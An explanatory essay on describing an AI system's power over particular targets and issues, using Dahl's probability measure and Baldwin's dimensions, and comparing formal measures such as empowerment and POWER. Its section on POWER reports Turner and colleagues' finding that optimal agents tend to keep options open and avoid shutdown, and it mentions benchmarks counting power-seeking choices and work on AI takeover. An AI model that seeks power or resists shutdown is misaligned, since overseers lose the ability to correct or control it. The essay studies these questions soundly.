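# Describing an AI System's Power by Whom It Affects and on What Issue

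## What does it mean to say that an AI system has power over someone?

Power over a person, organisation or government is the ability to make a particular response by that party more or less likely than it would otherwise be. Political scientists developed this way of describing power in the 1950s to discuss presidents, senators and city leaders. With some care, it also applies to AI systems such as the chatbots that millions of people consult and the software agents that buy things, write code and pay bills with permissions their owners give them. On this view, a system has power over a given party on a given matter rather than a general quantity of power, and it may have none over another party.

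It is hard to say which of two AI systems is more powerful without specifying over whom and in what respect. In an invented example, one system is a chat assistant with ten million users, whose answers about a coming referendum sway each user very slightly, such as by raising the probability of a yes vote from 0.50 to 0.52. The other is an accounts agent at a single manufacturing company, unknown outside the finance department. Every outgoing payment needs its approval, and if it withholds approval on a Friday, the suppliers almost certainly go unpaid over the weekend. The assistant might tip a national vote, while the agent can bring one firm to a halt.

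### Dahl's definition

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He gave the example of a man who stands on a street corner and commands all the drivers to keep to the right. The drivers comply, but most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends all the traffic left or right where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so a persuasive answer can count as an exercise of power, just as a threat can.

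In Dahl's view, the statement that the President has power over Congress is true but not very useful on its own. A fuller statement has four parts. The *base* is everything the President could draw on, including the veto, jobs to hand out, standing with the voters and charm. A base has no effect until someone uses it, and the *means* are the acts that use it, such as promising a job or threatening a veto. The *scope*, or more plainly the issue, is the set of responses these acts affect, such as whether the Senate passes a bill or fails to override a veto. The *amount* is expressed in probabilities. For AI systems, it helps to call the two parties the holder and the target. The holder is the system together with its tools, its permissions and all its running copies.

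To get the amount, let p1 be the probability that the target responds in a certain way if the holder performs a certain act, and p2 the probability of the same response if the holder does not. Dahl called the amount M, from the German *Macht*:

M = p1 − p2

M runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the target always responds when the holder acts and never responds when the holder doesn't. At 0, the act makes no difference, meaning the act and the response are statistically independent.

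Dahl's first worked case is a televised appeal for higher taxes. The Senate votes for the increase with probability 0.4 if the President makes the appeal and 0.1 if he does not, so his power over the Senate on this issue, by this means, is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The Senate still probably refuses, so a holder can have real power and usually lose. It is easier to make the reverse mistake of treating a high chance of success as great power. Dahl also imagines a 0.9 probability that the Senate will let a veto stand if the President promises judgeships to five key senators. That figure is only p1, the probability when he makes the promise. If the probability would also be 0.9 without the promise, then the promise gives him no power over the Senate on the veto.

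In the other case, both parties and the issue stay the same, and the amount of power changes with the means. A student, Jones, has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. His teacher politely asks him to read it, and the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is zero. The teacher then threatens to fail him in the course. The chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

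One of Dahl's three necessary conditions for power is that the act comes before the response, by however little. Instant compliance with a company president's every new policy doesn't show that he is in charge if the head of sales proposed each one to him beforehand. Dahl met a version of this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their roll-call votes. A senator with no influence who always guessed the majority and voted with it would have ranked first, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, a shopping recommender that lists what its customers had already decided to buy has an excellent record because it predicts their choices without influencing them.

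The parties must also have some connection. Dahl left "connection" undefined and valued the condition mainly as a way to discard cases early. For example, an AI model on a sealed computer, whose output nobody reads or runs, has no power over a bank, however good it is at breaking into banks. The two probabilities must differ too.

The probability p1 can also be smaller than p2, which makes M negative, and Dahl calls this negative power. For example, a father asks his son to stay at home on Saturday and mow the lawn, and the son, who would otherwise have stayed in, goes swimming. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, described this as a kind of spite reaction and pointed out that a holder who expects it can still get what he wants by asking for the opposite. The sign of M is worth recording for AI systems because some people may distrust a chatbot enough to move away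 from whatever it recommends, and an evaluator who looked only for movement towards the recommendation would miss this power.

The subtraction gives the same M whether or not the holder meant to have the effect. Somebody has to decide which response counts as the positive direction, and the holder's aims are one guide to that decision, but the calculation doesn't otherwise use them. This is convenient because an evaluator can estimate both probabilities without settling the dispute over whether a language model intends anything.

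It is less clear whether Dahl kept this view. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the international relations scholar David Baldwin observes that to "get" someone to do something ordinarily implies a purpose, and that Dahl rewrote his definition around the holder's preferences in 1976. The revision made it easier to handle what Carl Friedrich had called the rule of anticipated reactions, which is that people often do what a powerful party wants before it acts. M can be badly wrong in such cases. Suppose a supplier rewrites all its invoices to suit a customer's approval software before the software has rejected any. The supplier then behaves the same way whether or not a rejection comes, so an M computed on rejections is about zero.

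That does not seem a reason to bring intentions back in. Baldwin argues in *Power and International Relations*, a handbook chapter, that a causal idea of power can cover unintended effects. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates for domestic reasons, it still affects the rest of the world. The problem in the invoice example is the baseline, meaning what would happen without the holder of power. If we compare the supplier's conduct with its conduct towards a customer that has no such software, or has a human clerk doing the job, we can see the power that the original baseline missed.

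### From people to AI systems

Dahl limited power to relations among people, whether individuals or human groups such as offices, governments and nation-states. He acknowledged that the word is used more broadly in common speech, but left out other relations because those among people gave him enough to study. Saying that an AI system holds power therefore extends his definition.

The calculation extends easily to AI systems, since p1 and p2 do not depend on what kind of thing holds the power. The result is harder to interpret, because an AI system acts on permissions and instructions from others, and some of the power that an evaluator attributes to the system may belong to the company behind it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that AI systems can hide where control really lies, and that providers may keep more influence over them than they publicly admit. It also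 notes that users who believe, rightly or wrongly, that a system is more competent than they are may unintentionally give it authority that it has no formal claim to.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) formalizes the extension for one narrow case, in which an AI can only give advice. In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move the course of events from that default. This power is zero if the messages have no effect, which matches Dahl's condition. For example, if ε is 0.3 and the adviser recommends a turning that the driver would never have taken alone, then p1 is 0.3, p2 is 0 and M is 0.3.

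Oberman also makes ε change with use. For example, someone starts by asking an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way unaided. An M measured in the first week would understate the assistant's power in the fiftieth, even if the software had not changed. However, these results come from a deliberately simple model and do not show how large ε is for any real assistant.

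*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) extends the idea to whole societies. It places AI beside the state, enterprises and the people as a fourth centre of power, and treats power as shaped more by patterns of interaction than by possession. It argues that AI's power currently shows most clearly in what people know and in the stories that circulate among them. That may well be right about AI as a whole, but it does not help distinguish the chat assistant from the accounts agent.

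### Over whom, and on what

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin objected that students of international relations still described states as strong or weak as if strength were useful for every purpose. He argued that if power is a kind of causation, any claim about it must state or at least imply who is influencing whom with respect to what. In a later chapter, he borrows the reason from the political scientist Jack Nagel, which is that "X has power" sounds complete but is incomplete in the same way as "X causes." "This AI system is powerful" is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify whom the system affects or on what issue. Several formal measures used in AI research give an agent's power as a single value with no target or issue attached, so the same objection applies to them.

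Baldwin wanted to use this to explain "the paradox of unrealized power", in which parties rich in resources keep failing to get what they want. His most painful case was the United States in Vietnam. A common explanation is that clumsy or timid leaders wasted the resources they had. Baldwin thought it more likely that observers had misjudged the resources, which can be useful for one purpose but not another, just as a great bridge hand may be little help in poker. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but be useless for rescuing a captured ship at short notice.

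Baldwin preferred this account for two reasons. First, analysts who blame failures on a lack of skill or will can excuse any wrong prediction by saying that the leaders lacked resolve. Second, they consider the target too late. A threat to beat a masochist would fail however skillfully it was made, so an analyst who credits the person making the threat with power before asking about the target has already made a mistake.

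Some resources even turn into liabilities when the issue changes. Baldwin remarked that threatening voters with nuclear attack guarantees defeat in a New Haven mayoral election. Money, by contrast, is easy to use across issues, because the same dollar can buy a meal or a haircut. This property is called fungibility, and Baldwin put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a political resource has much of it. The abilities of a general-purpose AI model may be more fungible than tanks, since Baldwin ranked information, with money and time, among the more fungible resources, and a language model works almost entirely with information. But how useful those abilities are has to be checked for each issue.

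This account separates capability from power, which talk of "powerful AI" tends to merge. A capability is something a system can do, such as write code that breaks into a network or argue a case well. In Dahl's terms, it belongs to the base, while power is an effect on a target. Dahl granted that people study bases because differences in base probably lead to differences in response, but someone still has to show that they do. The accounts agent may well run on a weaker model than the chat assistant and score worse on every test of reasoning. Its power over the firm's payments comes almost entirely from a permission. If the finance director revokes that permission, the agent loses this power, even though its test scores stay the same.

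One objection to defining power by its effects is that we could then know who has power only after the event. Baldwin attributes this objection to John Mearsheimer, who prefers to count a state's material resources. Baldwin replies that the objection is wrong because effects can be potential, and estimating them in advance is difficult but not impossible. A conditional probability can describe what would happen if someone performed an act that no one has yet performed. But the estimate requires a specified purpose. In Baldwin's example, whether an architect has enough materials depends on whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

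### The idea of a profile

If every statement of power needs a target and an issue, a description of an AI system's power will be a collection of such statements. A *profile* is a table of them, in which each entry gives the system's power over one target on one issue under stated conditions. In its barest form, before anyone has measured anything, a profile with three entries could look like this:

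| Target | Issue | Means | p1 (system acts) | p2 (system does not act) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An individual user | Voting yes in a referendum | | | | |
| A company | Leaving suppliers unpaid over a weekend | | | | |
| A government department | Adopting a draft rule | | | | |

The chat assistant's power in the first row would be 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. If withholding approval leaves the suppliers unpaid with probability 0.99, and they would otherwise have gone unpaid with probability 0.02, the accounts agent's power in the second row is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. These invented figures show where each system's power lies, but they do not settle which system is more powerful overall. Dahl thought that questions of this kind had only arbitrary answers unless one had first decided to treat the targets as comparable. A full profile would have more columns, including one for costs.

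Organisations and governments need their own rows because of a gap that Riker noticed. In a committee of three members with equal votes and no influence on one another, M is zero for every pair of members, although together they decide everything. Listing the committee itself as a target fixes this, much as Dahl treated the Senate. Suppose an AI system holds one of the three votes and the other two members each vote as if by coin toss. The motion passes with probability 0.75 if the system votes yes and 0.25 if it votes no. With a no vote as the baseline, the system's M over the committee is therefore 0.5.

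It is fair to worry that listing an AI system's power by person and issue would take too many rows. Harold and Margaret Sprout, whom Baldwin quotes on the capabilities of states, estimated that covering every country in every imaginable contingency would require millions of combinations, and added that nobody needs such a complete list. Most contingencies are too remote to matter. The analyst can drop these and keep the cases where the answer is both important and uncertain, defining each case as broadly or narrowly as the purpose requires.

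There is no accepted standard for a profile of this kind. The columns above come from Dahl, and the requirement to name a target and an issue comes from Baldwin. Both were writing about people and states. Combining their ideas in one table for an AI system is a proposal that no laboratory or regulator is required to follow.

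## What do single-number measures of power compute?

The best-known formal measures of power in AI research capture how much an agent can do from its current situation, whatever its goals, so each formula returns one value for the whole situation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) adopts the dispositional view from philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. This is power *to* do things, rather than power *over* somebody, as in Dahl's definition. Empowerment, POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the ordinary word) and individual power are all measures of this kind, but they can give different results for the same situation.

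### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a quantity an artificial agent could try to increase when it had no assigned task. The idea comes from communication engineering. It treats the agent's actions as the message sent and the state of the world some steps later as the message received. Empowerment is high if a person who saw only the later state could usually work out what the agent had done.

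Mutual information, written I(A; S′), puts a number on this. It is the average number of bits by which seeing the later state S′ reduces an observer's uncertainty about the action A. The figure depends on how the agent picks its actions, since an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. The definition therefore uses the best case over every possible p(a), the probability of picking each action:

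Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel. In a deterministic world, where each action has one result, it reduces to log2 of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and an observer can tell apart. A controller that can set a lamp to any of 16 colours has log2 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. A system that can approve or refuse a loan has log2 2 = 1 bit. The formula counts outcomes but has no term for the people they affect, so it ranks the lamp controller far above the loan system, even though a refused loan may keep an applicant from buying a house.

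Noise can lower empowerment. If a faulty link reverses the loan system's decision one time in ten, an approved loan leaves some doubt about what the system decided, and empowerment falls to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, where 0.469 is the uncertainty, in bits, of a one-in-ten event. If the link reversed half the decisions at random, empowerment would be zero. If it reversed all of them, empowerment would return to 1 bit, because an observer could again infer every decision without error.

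The original definition of empowerment uses a fixed number of actions, n, and measures only their effect on the state after the last one. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their small environments, the value depends on whether n is even, so it never settles as n grows. They also describe two starting states with equal empowerment for every n, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a final state independently. They concede that the definition could be fixed, perhaps by measuring the channel capacity from actions to the whole path rather than to its end.

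Researchers later applied empowerment to people. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani suggested that a robot could follow empowerment-based rules, including one to keep a human's empowerment high, instead of Asimov's laws of robotics. Turner and colleagues report from earlier work that, in games with one human player and one software player, software that minimizes the human's empowerment behaves like an adversary, and software that maximizes it is helpful. But that help may disempower other people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites a preprint in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments, a loss that an evaluator would miss by measuring only the user's empowerment.

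### POWER

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A reward function R assigns those rewards and stands for one possible goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The optimal value V*(s, γ) for a given R is the largest discounted total the agent could collect from state s if it played perfectly. POWER averages this over many possible goals:

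POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

If the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two places and stay in the one it picks gets the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With k such places, the average is k/(k + 1). The loan system, with two options, therefore has a POWER of 2/3, and the lamp controller, with sixteen, has a POWER of 16/17, or about 0.94. Empowerment ranks the two systems in the same order, but the sixteenth colour adds almost nothing to POWER.

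These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the reward sits on the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. They therefore prove claims about *most* distributions. For any distribution, they consider every way of shuffling which state gets which reward. A state with more options can have less POWER under some of these shuffles, but never under a majority of them. This works well for a theorem about tendencies, where nobody knows the agent's goal. But an evaluator scoring one deployed system has to pick one distribution, and if she spreads reward evenly over lamp colours and loan decisions, she is treating them as equally important.

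The discount rate γ matters when an agent can keep some options but not others. For example, suppose a robot in a workshop can stay there or step into a storeroom, which it must leave on the next step. The robot's POWER in the workshop is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is near 0, only the next step counts, and the robot can pick the better room for that step, so its POWER is about 2/3. When γ is near 1, its POWER falls to about 7/12 (0.58), because it can spend at most every other step in the storeroom.

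Perfect play is a strong assumption. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some ticket would win it. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version that replaces perfect play with the best course of action the agent knows. In their example, there are five possible final states, and two of them can each be reached only by one particular action among more than anyone could ever try. With uniform rewards and γ at 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the final states, and to 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five, though its surroundings stay the same. By the same reasoning, swapping in a more skilled model could raise an AI system's power without changing its permissions.

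Turner and colleagues built POWER to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and often to avoid being shut down, since an agent that is switched off has no options left. They note that the theorem covers optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and many real tasks are only partly observable. They also say that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents, so the theory of power *to* has no general result about power *over*.

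### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a quantity that an AI system could raise on people's behalf without knowing what those people want. The power in question is the human's. For each goal g on a list of possible goals, let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines these probabilities:

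I = log2 of the sum over g of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is the reliability parameter. C comes from a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes, whereas the basic form of POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally.

Suppose one person can certainly attain either of two goals and another has an even chance at each of four. The first has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit for any ζ. The second has log2(4 × 0.5) = 1 bit when ζ = 1, which ties with the first, but log2(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits when ζ = 2. It takes four even-chance goals to match two certain ones when ζ is 1, eight when ζ is 2 and sixteen when ζ is 3. We could not determine which value of ζ is right by experimenting on either person.

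Heitzig and Potham narrow the choice of ζ with axioms. One axiom requires power to rise when some probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, because they consider a choice between two certain outcomes better than a choice between two coin tosses. Together with the other axioms, this implies that ζ is greater than 1. They then argue for ζ = 2. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes at will, individual power is log2 k. If chance picks each outcome with probability 1/k whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log2 k. They suggest treating chance as the powerful party in the second case, so that the person's power should be −log2 k, which requires ζ = 2. Anyone who does not think of chance as a rival party can reject this argument.

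The parameter ζ also affects how many options a robot should offer a person. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who finds it harder to pick the right option as the menu grows. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how precisely the person chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19. Going from 19 options to 100 would lower the person's individual power from 2.4 bits to 1.5, while raising empowerment from 4.2 bits to 6.6. With ζ = 1, a longer menu always gives a higher value.

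The loan example shows how unreliable control affects each of the three measures. The figures below are calculated with each final outcome as one goal, no discounting of goals, and rewards drawn uniformly.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a lamp to any of 16 colours | 4 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Approve or refuse a loan | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Approve or refuse, reversed one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
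| Approve or refuse, always reversed, decider unaware | 1 | 0.67 | minus infinity |

In the last row a perfect player would simply press the other button, so POWER stays at 0.67. Individual power follows the decider's actual behaviour. Neither goal ever comes about, the sum is zero, and its logarithm has no finite value. (Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring that the person's current state always satisfies some goal on the list.)

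The table doesn't include the loan applicant. Dahl's subtraction, with refusal as the baseline, gives a working loan system an M of 1 over whether the applicant gets the loan, and it gives the lamp controller an M of 0.

Individual power is also limited as a description of AI systems. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot that raises a person's power might gain even more for itself, for example by doing research and sharing findings that only the robot can understand. The person's measured power could rise steadily while the robot's power over that person rose faster.

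### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment and individual power through a quantity they call goal revelation. Imagine watching someone use a machine without knowing what they want. Goal revelation is the number of bits you would learn about their goal from everything that happens. Their main theorem, in a preprint dated November 2026, is a chain:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions carry ≤ empowerment

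Each link has a simple reason. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can guess the goal from the result, and a standard inequality due to Robert Fano converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits. With two goals, each attained 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is 0.531 bits. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the observer cannot learn more about the goal than those actions carry. The actions, in turn, cannot carry more than the most informative behaviour possible would, and that is empowerment. (To make the last step work, the authors measure empowerment over whole paths, much as Turner and colleagues had suggested.)

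So enough individual power guarantees some empowerment, but even a lot of empowerment doesn't guarantee individual power. In one worked example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides what the person can control. The robot can give the person control of seven switches but block every route to the goals. At each step the person may flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and open the routes. The person can then reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never go, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the switches, and the person couldn't reach any of the goals they might have. Adding more switches and steps widens the gap between the two empowerment values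 without limit.

Goal revelation can also be high when individual power collapses. For example, a device might have one button for each of two goals. Each button works nine times in ten and otherwise produces the same failure, so an observer of the outcome learns 0.9 bits about the user's goal. If someone crosses the wires and the user keeps pressing the button labeled with their goal, the user's chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because every outcome except the failure still identifies one goal. A statistic that stays the same when the goal labels are swapped cannot detect this drop.

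Both examples are artificial, so the paper also reports simulations in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In these, a person chose among eight actions that led to five possible outcomes, and every outcome counted as a goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. In larger environments, with twelve actions and eight outcomes, the first two figures fell to 0.70 and 0.56.

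Agreement on the single best state was weaker. Empowerment and revelation picked the same one in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. The paper compares this to a coin flip, which is fair as a warning but understates the agreement a little, since random picks among 50 states would coincide only 2 per cent of the time. The state with the highest floor was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. However, the set-up favoured agreement because there were no useless switches and no crossed wires. A designer could probably use any of the three quantities to weed out bad states in environments like these, but should not expect them to agree on the best one.

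The comparison covers less than the paper's title might suggest. It leaves out POWER, and the simulations use ζ = 1, which Heitzig and Potham's own axioms exclude. According to the paper, Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations, fresh copies of Claude and Gemini then looked for errors, and the human authors take full responsibility. The small examples are easy to check by hand, though, and the code is public. The paper also derives a lower bound on revelation that an operator could compute from interaction logs.

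### Measures that name a target

The switchboard example already contains a measure of power over someone, although it isn't presented as one. The person attains each goal with probability 1 when the robot opens the routes and with probability 0 when it hands over the switchboard. The difference between the two is M = 1 for the robot over the person on each of the four goals. An evaluator can therefore fill the rows of a profile using the probabilities C(g) from the individual power formula, as long as they are kept separate and compared under two policies of the AI system. The formula loses the target and the issue when it adds the probabilities together.

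Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, name the target from the start. They wanted teams of software agents that could survive the failure of a member. An assembly line makes more than the same workers would make separately, but any one of them can stop it. Their measure of agent j's power over agent i is:

power of j over i = (i's expected return if everyone acts as usual) − (i's expected return if j makes the single move that is worst for i)

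Li and Dennis illustrate it with a two-player game. The productive move earns a player 3 unless the other player attacks, in which case it earns 0. The defensive move earns 2 whatever the other does. The other player therefore has a power of 3 − 0 = 3 over a player who makes the productive move, and 2 − 2 = 0 over one who defends. If a player subtracts more than a third of a unit of reward for each unit of power the other holds, defending is the better choice. Li and Dennis trained agents with this kind of penalty in a simulated kitchen modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, and these agents held less power over one another than agents trained on reward alone.

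The baseline is what j usually does. If every move open to j takes ten points from i, then j has no power over i by this measure, since i loses the ten points whichever move j makes. Li and Dennis accept this result because they define power in relative terms. To measure how much j's presence harms i, an evaluator would have to change the baseline, as in the earlier example of the supplier's invoices. The measure also covers only harm, and only over one step, so it would capture only part of the harm from a slow campaign of small moves.

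Li and Dennis's measure has a holder and a target but no issue, since i's return lumps together everything that i values. We can add an issue by setting the return to 1 if the manufacturing company's suppliers get paid over the weekend and 0 if they don't. The expected return is then the probability of payment, and the formula becomes Dahl's subtraction with the worst available act. For the accounts agent, with the invented figures used earlier, the suppliers get paid with probability 0.98 on an ordinary weekend and 0.01 if the agent withholds approval. The difference is 0.97, the same size as before. Li and Dennis do not take this step, but it shows that their formula is closely related to Dahl's.

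POWER also has a multiplayer version. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos holds fixed what the other players do and averages, over a player's possible goals, the best result that player could expect. In a team project, your POWER is greatest if your teammates carry out your every instruction and smallest if they sabotage you. The main result is that when the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when every player is already responding as well as possible to the others.

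In chess, for example, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two players' rewards always sum to 0. Two beginners play so badly that either could win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, so each has a POWER of 1 and their combined POWER is 2. As both improve, neither can count on the other's mistakes, and their combined POWER shrinks towards 0. Stavrianos takes this as a sign that in competitive settings one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's.

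That is closer to power over others, but the value still describes only one player. In a two-player game the loser is obvious, but in a ten-player game the measure does not identify whose options have shrunk. One commenter on the post noted that the calculation also requires knowing what all the other players will do. Turner conceded in reply that fixing their strategies leaves out something important. In a game of chicken, a driver who convincingly threatens to tear off the steering wheel can make the other driver swerve. The threat works by changing the other driver's strategy, which the definition holds constant.

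The most direct attempt to turn Dahl's account into mathematics for this field is a six-day project by Gatlen Culp, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He extends the definition from one act and its absence to many possible acts, and adds measures for pairs of agents and for coalitions. He also lists three limits of Dahl's approach. It loses information when an act works through a chain of intermediate responses, it offers no principled way to compare power across issues, and it leaves open which actions to count and which party to treat as in control. All three would cause problems for anyone filling in a profile. The first, for example, applies to an AI system that persuades a manager to instruct a clerk. Culp describes the work as exploratory and partly abandoned and warns that some of its proofs and statements may be wrong, so it is better used as a list of problems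 than as a basis for further work.

### Power and power-seeking

Scores for power-seeking describe the choices an agent makes, while POWER describes the position the agent is in. Turner and colleagues call one action power-seeking compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER as the other action does.

Even for a perfect player, the best choice can be the option with less POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example with a fork in the road. One branch leads to a junction from which three final places are reachable, and its POWER is 3/4. The other leads to only two of those places but reaches them sooner, and its POWER is 2/3. If rewards are drawn at random, the third place is the best of the three only one time in three, so the branch with more POWER is the right choice for only a third of goals. For the rest, an agent would take the other branch because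 it is shorter, not out of restraint.

Tests of language models have to rely on observed behaviour. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), an early example, had software agents play text adventure games and counted how often they made power-seeking or otherwise harmful choices. A count like this estimates propensity, meaning how likely a system is to use an ability it has. The result depends on the situations the designers wrote into the test, and the power at stake in them is fictional.

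An agent's propensity to seek power doesn't determine its power over a target. An agent that tries to gain every privilege on a sealed test machine has a strong propensity but no power over anyone outside the machine. An accounts agent that has never withheld a payment would show no power-seeking on a test, but its M over whether the suppliers go unpaid would still be 0.97, because its good record changes neither of the two probabilities used to calculate M.

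## What would a profile have to record?

A target, an issue, a means and two probabilities are enough to calculate M, but somebody who has to act on the result also needs to know who can override the system, how quickly they can do it, and how much using the power costs. An M of 0.97 over a firm's payments could describe an agent that any clerk can override in a minute or one that nobody can override for days, and using that power could cost anywhere from five dollars to five million.

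Baldwin lists scope, domain, weight, costs and means among the more important dimensions of power. Scope is the issue, domain is the number of parties affected, and weight is the probability of an effect, which he says could also be called reliability. He treats scope and domain as the minimum to specify, and sees no single right answer about which other dimensions to include. A profile of an AI system needs further fields because the system's owner can copy it, connect it to new tools or replace it overnight. The proposed profile therefore has eleven fields: holder, target, issue, means and access, baseline, amount, reliability, costs, the target's ability to refuse or reverse, time and conditions, and propensity.

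### The holder

One model can count as several different holders of power, depending on its tools and how many copies are running. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to postpone a building project. A language model that can only reply in a chat window can draft a letter of objection, but a resident has to send it. If the model has an email account, it can send the letter itself. A thousand copies with a thousand accounts can make it look as if many members of the public are angry. To use invented figures, one letter might raise the probability of postponement from 0.10 to 0.11, and a thousand might raise it to 0.60. If an evaluator tests the model in a chat window and records only its name, readers can't tell which of these holders the result describes.

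Multiplying one copy's power by the number of copies does not work either, since M never exceeds 1. A thousand copies can divide up the work, but they also share the same blind spots and perhaps the same turns of phrase, which an alert clerk might notice. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that it is unclear how to tell AI systems apart and therefore how to count them. His argument does not require an answer, but a profile needs at least a rough one. The holder field should give the model version, its tools and permissions, the number of copies running, and whether they can communicate.

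It is harder to decide whose power it is. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a rough test in *Automatic Authorities*. One party very likely has power over another if it can make a large difference to the other, could have acted differently, and is not effectively controlled by anyone else. A system that only applies rules somebody wrote in advance may be just a tool, and the power then belongs to the people who put it in place. A system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale its makers cannot effectively control. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly have power over their users.

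That seems too hasty a conclusion about a chatbot as a whole, because the developer's control varies from issue to issue. When an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity's face, it is following its developer's policy, and Lazar himself describes such refusals as a way of using the model to govern users. But probably nobody at the developer has decided which of two seaside towns the chatbot should recommend to a particular family. Lazar's example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows how much power a developer can have. The chief executive of Northpointe, its developer, could affect thousands of bail decisions across several jurisdictions by choosing one understanding of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures and courts.

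An evaluator can settle much of this by applying Dahl's subtraction to the people who are supposed to be in control. Suppose the accounts agent is withholding a payment, which goes out with probability 0.99 if the finance director orders it and 0.01 if he doesn't. The director then has an M of 0.98 over the agent on this issue, and the power over the supplier is largely his. If his order can reach the agent only after the bank has closed for the weekend, his M for that weekend is 0, even if the company's rules put him in charge. The same calculation works for a developer that can change the agent's behaviour with an update. Several parties can have this control at once, so the entry should name each of them but need not divide the power into shares.

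### Target, issue and means

Lazar distinguishes between power over individuals, over groups with some internal structure (such as a company), and over aggregates without any (such as all the users of Facebook). He points out that a very small effect on each member of an aggregate can add up to a large effect on the whole, as in a closely divided election.

A profile that listed only individual voters would leave out an assistant's power over the election result. Suppose 1,000,001 people vote independently, each with a probability of 0.500 of voting yes, and an assistant raises this to 0.502. Its M over each voter is 0.002. The expected number of yes votes rises by about 2,000, while chance typically moves the total by only about 500. The probability that yes wins therefore rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999, and the assistant's M over the electorate is about 0.5. Real voters react to the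 same news and to one another, so real totals vary much more than this, and the assistant's power over the result would be smaller.

An entry must name the issue to show that two parties have power over each other. In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), Baldwin imagines that A can get B to play the piano while B can get A to rake the yard. It's unclear which of them has more power, because piano playing and raking have no common unit. Similarly, a company can have power over its software agent on whether the agent runs, while the agent has power over the company on whether the company's bills get paid.

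Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. He uses "scope" to mean how much of a person's life the power reaches, which is broader than Dahl's use of the word, and "concentration" to mean how many people one party has power over. A profile doesn't need separate columns for scope and concentration, since a reader can see scope by counting the issues with substantial entries for one target, and concentration by counting the targets with substantial entries for one holder.

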